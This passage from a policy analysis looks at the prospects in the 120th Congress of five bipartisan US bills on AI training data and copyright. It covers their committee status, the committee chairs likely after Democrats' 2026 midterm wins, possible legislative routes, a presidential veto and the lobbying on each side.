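The sponsors will soon have a chance to redraft, because any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress, the 119th, ends at noon on 3 January 2027 will lapse. A member would then have to reintroduce it in the 120th Congress, where it would get a new number and go back to a committee, and its sponsor would have to collect cosponsors again.

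Reintroducing a bill is easy, but sponsors don't always do it quickly. The first TRAIN Act lapsed in January 2025, and Welch didn't reintroduce it until 24 July, more than six months into a two-year Congress.

### Where the five bills stand

| Bill | Sponsor | Cosponsors | Committee | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIN Act, S. 2455 | Welch (D) | 3: Blackburn (R), Hawley (R), Schiff (D) | Senate Judiciary | In committee, July 2026 |
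| TRAIN Act, H.R. 7209 | Dean (D) | 3: Moran (R), Laurel Lee (R), Greg Casar (D) | House Judiciary | Introduced, no floor vote, November 2026 |
| CLEAR Act, S. 3813 | Schiff (D) | 1: Curtis (R) | Senate Judiciary | Introduced, no floor vote, August 2026 |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, S. 2367 | Hawley (R) | 2: Blumenthal (D), Welch (D) | Senate Judiciary | Introduced, no floor vote, October 2026 |
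| COPIED Media Act, S. 1396 | Cantwell (D) | 2: Blackburn (R), Heinrich (D) | Senate Commerce | In committee, May 2026 |

To advance a bill, a committee usually holds a hearing and then a markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. None of the five bills appears to have got that far. The official record of the U.S. Congress (2025) shows that the Senate TRAIN Act was referred to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. Six months are missing from that record, but PolicySoup's *TRAIN Act*, a bill-tracking page, still listed the bill as in committee in July 2026.

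The House version has gained a little support. According to *TRAIN Act*, by PRIA, another tracking service, Lee joined as a cosponsor in March 2026 and Casar in July. PRIA's *CLEAR Act* lists only one cosponsor, Curtis, who joined at the start.

All five bills have support from both parties, which is unusual and helpful, but only twelve of the 535 members of Congress (eight senators and four representatives) have sponsored or cosponsored any of them.

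### Who will run the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. They will hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to Associated Press' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). They had at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats as of 10 November, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). Republicans have controlled both chambers since January 2025, so every committee will get a new chair.

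Committee chairs largely decide which bills get a hearing and a markup. Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the senior Democrat on House Judiciary, asked colleagues on 13 November to back him as its chairman (Zimmermann, *Raskin asks colleagues to back him for House Judiciary Committee chairman*, 2026). Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island plans to succeed the retiring Dick Durbin as the top Democrat on Senate Judiciary, according to Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*.

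The chairs of the committees' intellectual property panels are less certain. Hank Johnson of Georgia has been the senior Democrat on the House panel and Schiff on the Senate panel, so they are natural candidates, but a more senior colleague could still claim either post. If Schiff chaired the Senate panel, he could hold hearings on both the CLEAR Act, which he sponsored, and the TRAIN Act, which he cosponsored.

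Cantwell may be in an even better position. The COPIED Media Act went to the Commerce Committee, where she has been the senior Democrat, and she is in line to chair the whole committee. As chair, she wouldn't need Whitehouse's help to bring her bill to a vote.

The eight senators' terms all run until at least January 2029. Only Blackburn might leave early, because she entered the race for governor of Tennessee and couldn't hold both offices. Her departure would hurt the chances of the three proposals she backs. Every House seat was up for election in 2026, but Dean and Moran, who lead the TRAIN Act there, represent districts that are normally safe for their parties.

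### The copyright business that has moved

On 30 June 2026, the House panel held a hearing called "A Midlife Crisis? IP and the Internet After 40". Most of the discussion concerned foreign piracy sites and digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance. But Sean Astin, the president of SAG-AFTRA, raised the use of copyrighted material without permission and told members that "Opt-out isn't consent", according to Legis1's *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms* (2026). Raskin, Johnson and their Republican counterparts all talked about protecting creative industries without putting up unnecessary barriers to AI, a position consistent with voting for or against any of the five bills.

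Three other proposals have made more progress:

- **The NO FAKES Act** would give people federal rights over their own voice and likeness. Legis1 reported that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously, although the Software & Information Industry Association, a tech trade group, had reservations about parts of it.
- **Site-blocking bills** would let US courts order internet providers to block foreign piracy sites. Members introduced related versions in both chambers in autumn 2026, according to Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy*.
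- **H.R. 6028** would take the Copyright Office out from under the Library of Congress and have the president appoint its head, with the Senate's approval. The House passed it by voice vote in June without holding a hearing on it, Joe Mullin of the EFF complained in an article collected in Techdirt's *Copyright office stories*.

Like the training bills, these bills lapse in January if they haven't become law. They show that Congress can still agree on copyright, at least when it doesn't have to decide whether training is fair use. Actors' voices and foreign pirate sites are also easier subjects to legislate on, because few American companies want to defend the other side.

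Two of these bills could affect training indirectly. A site-blocking order against a shadow library would make it harder for an American developer to download its books, though the developer could still download them from another country. H.R. 6028 matters more for the CLEAR Act. If the president chose the Register of Copyrights, an appointee of an administration that considers training lawful might decide how much detail developers' notices must contain. The Act's supporters could avoid that risk by specifying the required detail in the bill.

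### Routes into law

A training bill could pass on its own. In the House, a simple majority is enough, and Democrats will have one with about 40 votes to spare. The Senate is harder, because it usually takes 60 votes to end debate. If all 54 Democrats supported a bill, it would still need six Republicans, and only three have sponsored any of these five bills. The Senate can skip that step only if no senator objects.

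The 2018 law that reformed music licensing is the encouraging precedent. It passed the House without a vote against it and the Senate by unanimous consent. But by then streaming services and most of the music business had agreed on its terms, because the services wanted protection from lawsuits over songs whose owners they couldn't find. AI developers might want a similar bargain, with lower damages for past copying in return for disclosure or payment, but none of the five bills offers one.

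A second route is a provision in a broad federal AI law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described it as the best chance yet for significant federal action on AI, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Adding a copyright dispute might not help a draft that already has so many opponents. Blackburn's draft already takes this route by combining the TRAIN Act with dozens of other AI rules.

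A broad law is attractive to copyright owners because the administration and many developers want one national rule to replace state AI laws. Members who care about copyright could refuse to support that rule unless it included a disclosure requirement. But they would have to watch the wording, because a law that overrode state rules on AI might also cancel California's requirement to post training-data summaries, and owners would then lose one disclosure law to get another.

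The third possibility is to attach a short training bill to other copyright legislation, or to a spending bill that has to pass. Congress created the Copyright Office's small-claims tribunal this way. The House passed the tribunal bill 410 to 6 in 2019, but it stalled in the Senate until Congress added it to the year-end spending law in December 2020, which President Trump signed. The TRAIN Act is only a few pages long, so it would fit. The NO FAKES Act would be an obvious partner because many of the same performers' and music groups want both, though its supporters may not want to risk a unanimous bill by adding a disputed one.

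### The White House and the veto

The White House has asked Congress to leave fair use to the courts. The request isn't binding, but the president can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat supported the bill, an override would need 32 House Republicans and 13 Republican senators, or slightly fewer if Democrats finished with more seats than the early counts showed.

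So in practice a bill needs the president to sign it or let it become law without his signature. He would have an obvious reason to veto a bill that ended fair use for training, but less reason to veto a disclosure bill. Republican sponsors would also help, because he might be less inclined to sign a bill that looked like part of a challenge to him from the new Congress. The Associated Press's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* (2026) expected such a challenge after two years of unified Republican control.

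Democrats could get some information about AI training without passing a law. Jenner & Block noted that most House committee chairs can issue subpoenas on their own, while the Senate Judiciary chair generally needs the senior Republican's agreement or a committee vote. A House chair could demand documents about the Justice Department's brief for OpenAI, or ask developers how they chose the books they trained on. That might produce useful evidence for a bill, but it wouldn't give an individual novelist the right to find out whether her own work was used.

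### Lobbying and competition for time

Copyright owners have assembled long lists of supporters. The TRAIN Act's backers include the record industry, scientific publishers and IATSE, the union for film and theatre crews, according to Representative Madeleine Dean's office. More than 25 groups support the CLEAR Act, according to *WHAT THEY’RE SAYING* (2026), from Sen. Schiff's office. News organisations are more prominent behind the COPIED Media Act. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Blackburn, Heinrich Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Transparency, Combat AI Deepfakes* lists newspapers, broadcasters and the journalists' union among its supporters. Local newspapers and broadcasters exist in every congressional district, an advantage few AI companies can match.

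Endorsing a bill takes little effort, and several groups support more than one, so a list of endorsements doesn't show which bill they would work hardest to pass. If record labels spend their time with senators on the NO FAKES Act and site-blocking, they may have little left for the TRAIN Act. Publishers seem to think the election has helped them. Their trade group, Digital Content Next, wrote in November that Democratic control opens new opportunities on copyright, according to Newsroom America's *Tag*.

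Tech trade groups such as Chamber of Progress, which opposed the first TRAIN Act, are on the other side. Their job is easier because they only have to keep a committee chair from scheduling a bill. The two sides' spending is hard to compare because federal lobbying reports give one total for everything a company or trade group lobbied on. A large developer's total therefore combines copyright with data centres, taxes and export rules.

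Time may be a bigger obstacle than opposition. Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills across the two chambers by September 2026. In the same week, McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI, but warned that regulation might not come quickly. Giella lists rogue AI agents, data centres and privacy among the subjects of other bills. A senator who can get only one AI bill to the floor might well consider those subjects more urgent than training records.

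AI legislation will also have to compete with other priorities. Jenner & Block expected Senate Democrats to concentrate on oversight, the cost of living, health care and the Iran war. The Judiciary Committee will have nominees to consider as well. Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer as majority leader in early December, according to Trapnell's *Chuck Schumer’s Retirement Sets Up Senate Leadership Battle*, and he will control the floor schedule.

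### The proposal with the fewest obstacles

The TRAIN Act would be the easiest of the five to pass. A member can vote for it without rejecting the White House's advice. Identical bills are already in both chambers, each backed by two Democrats and two Republicans. It would also require less initial work from developers and federal agencies than the CLEAR Act.

As a subcommittee chair, Schiff could help the CLEAR Act a lot. But its inventory requirement gives the whole industry a reason to oppose it at once, and universities that release free models might object too.

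Of the bills that would require permission, the COPIED Media Act has the best chance of a committee vote because Cantwell is likely to be chair. It would still need six Republican votes in the Senate and could face a veto. She could make passage easier by separating the provisions on deepfakes and labelling from the clause on training, but that would leave copyright owners without the part they most want. S. 2367 faces the same obstacles and covers much more, including personal information, so companies outside generative AI would probably oppose it too. Blackburn's proposed ban on the fair use defence conflicts most directly with the White House's position, and she may not be in the Senate to argue for it.

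The TRAIN Act's main weakness is that few members have shown interest in it. Two years after Welch introduced it, it had four sponsors in each chamber and no recorded committee vote. Its constitutional problem and its lack of a record-keeping duty would also come up at any serious markup. Adding that duty would make the bill more useful to authors but more expensive for developers, and so a little harder to pass.
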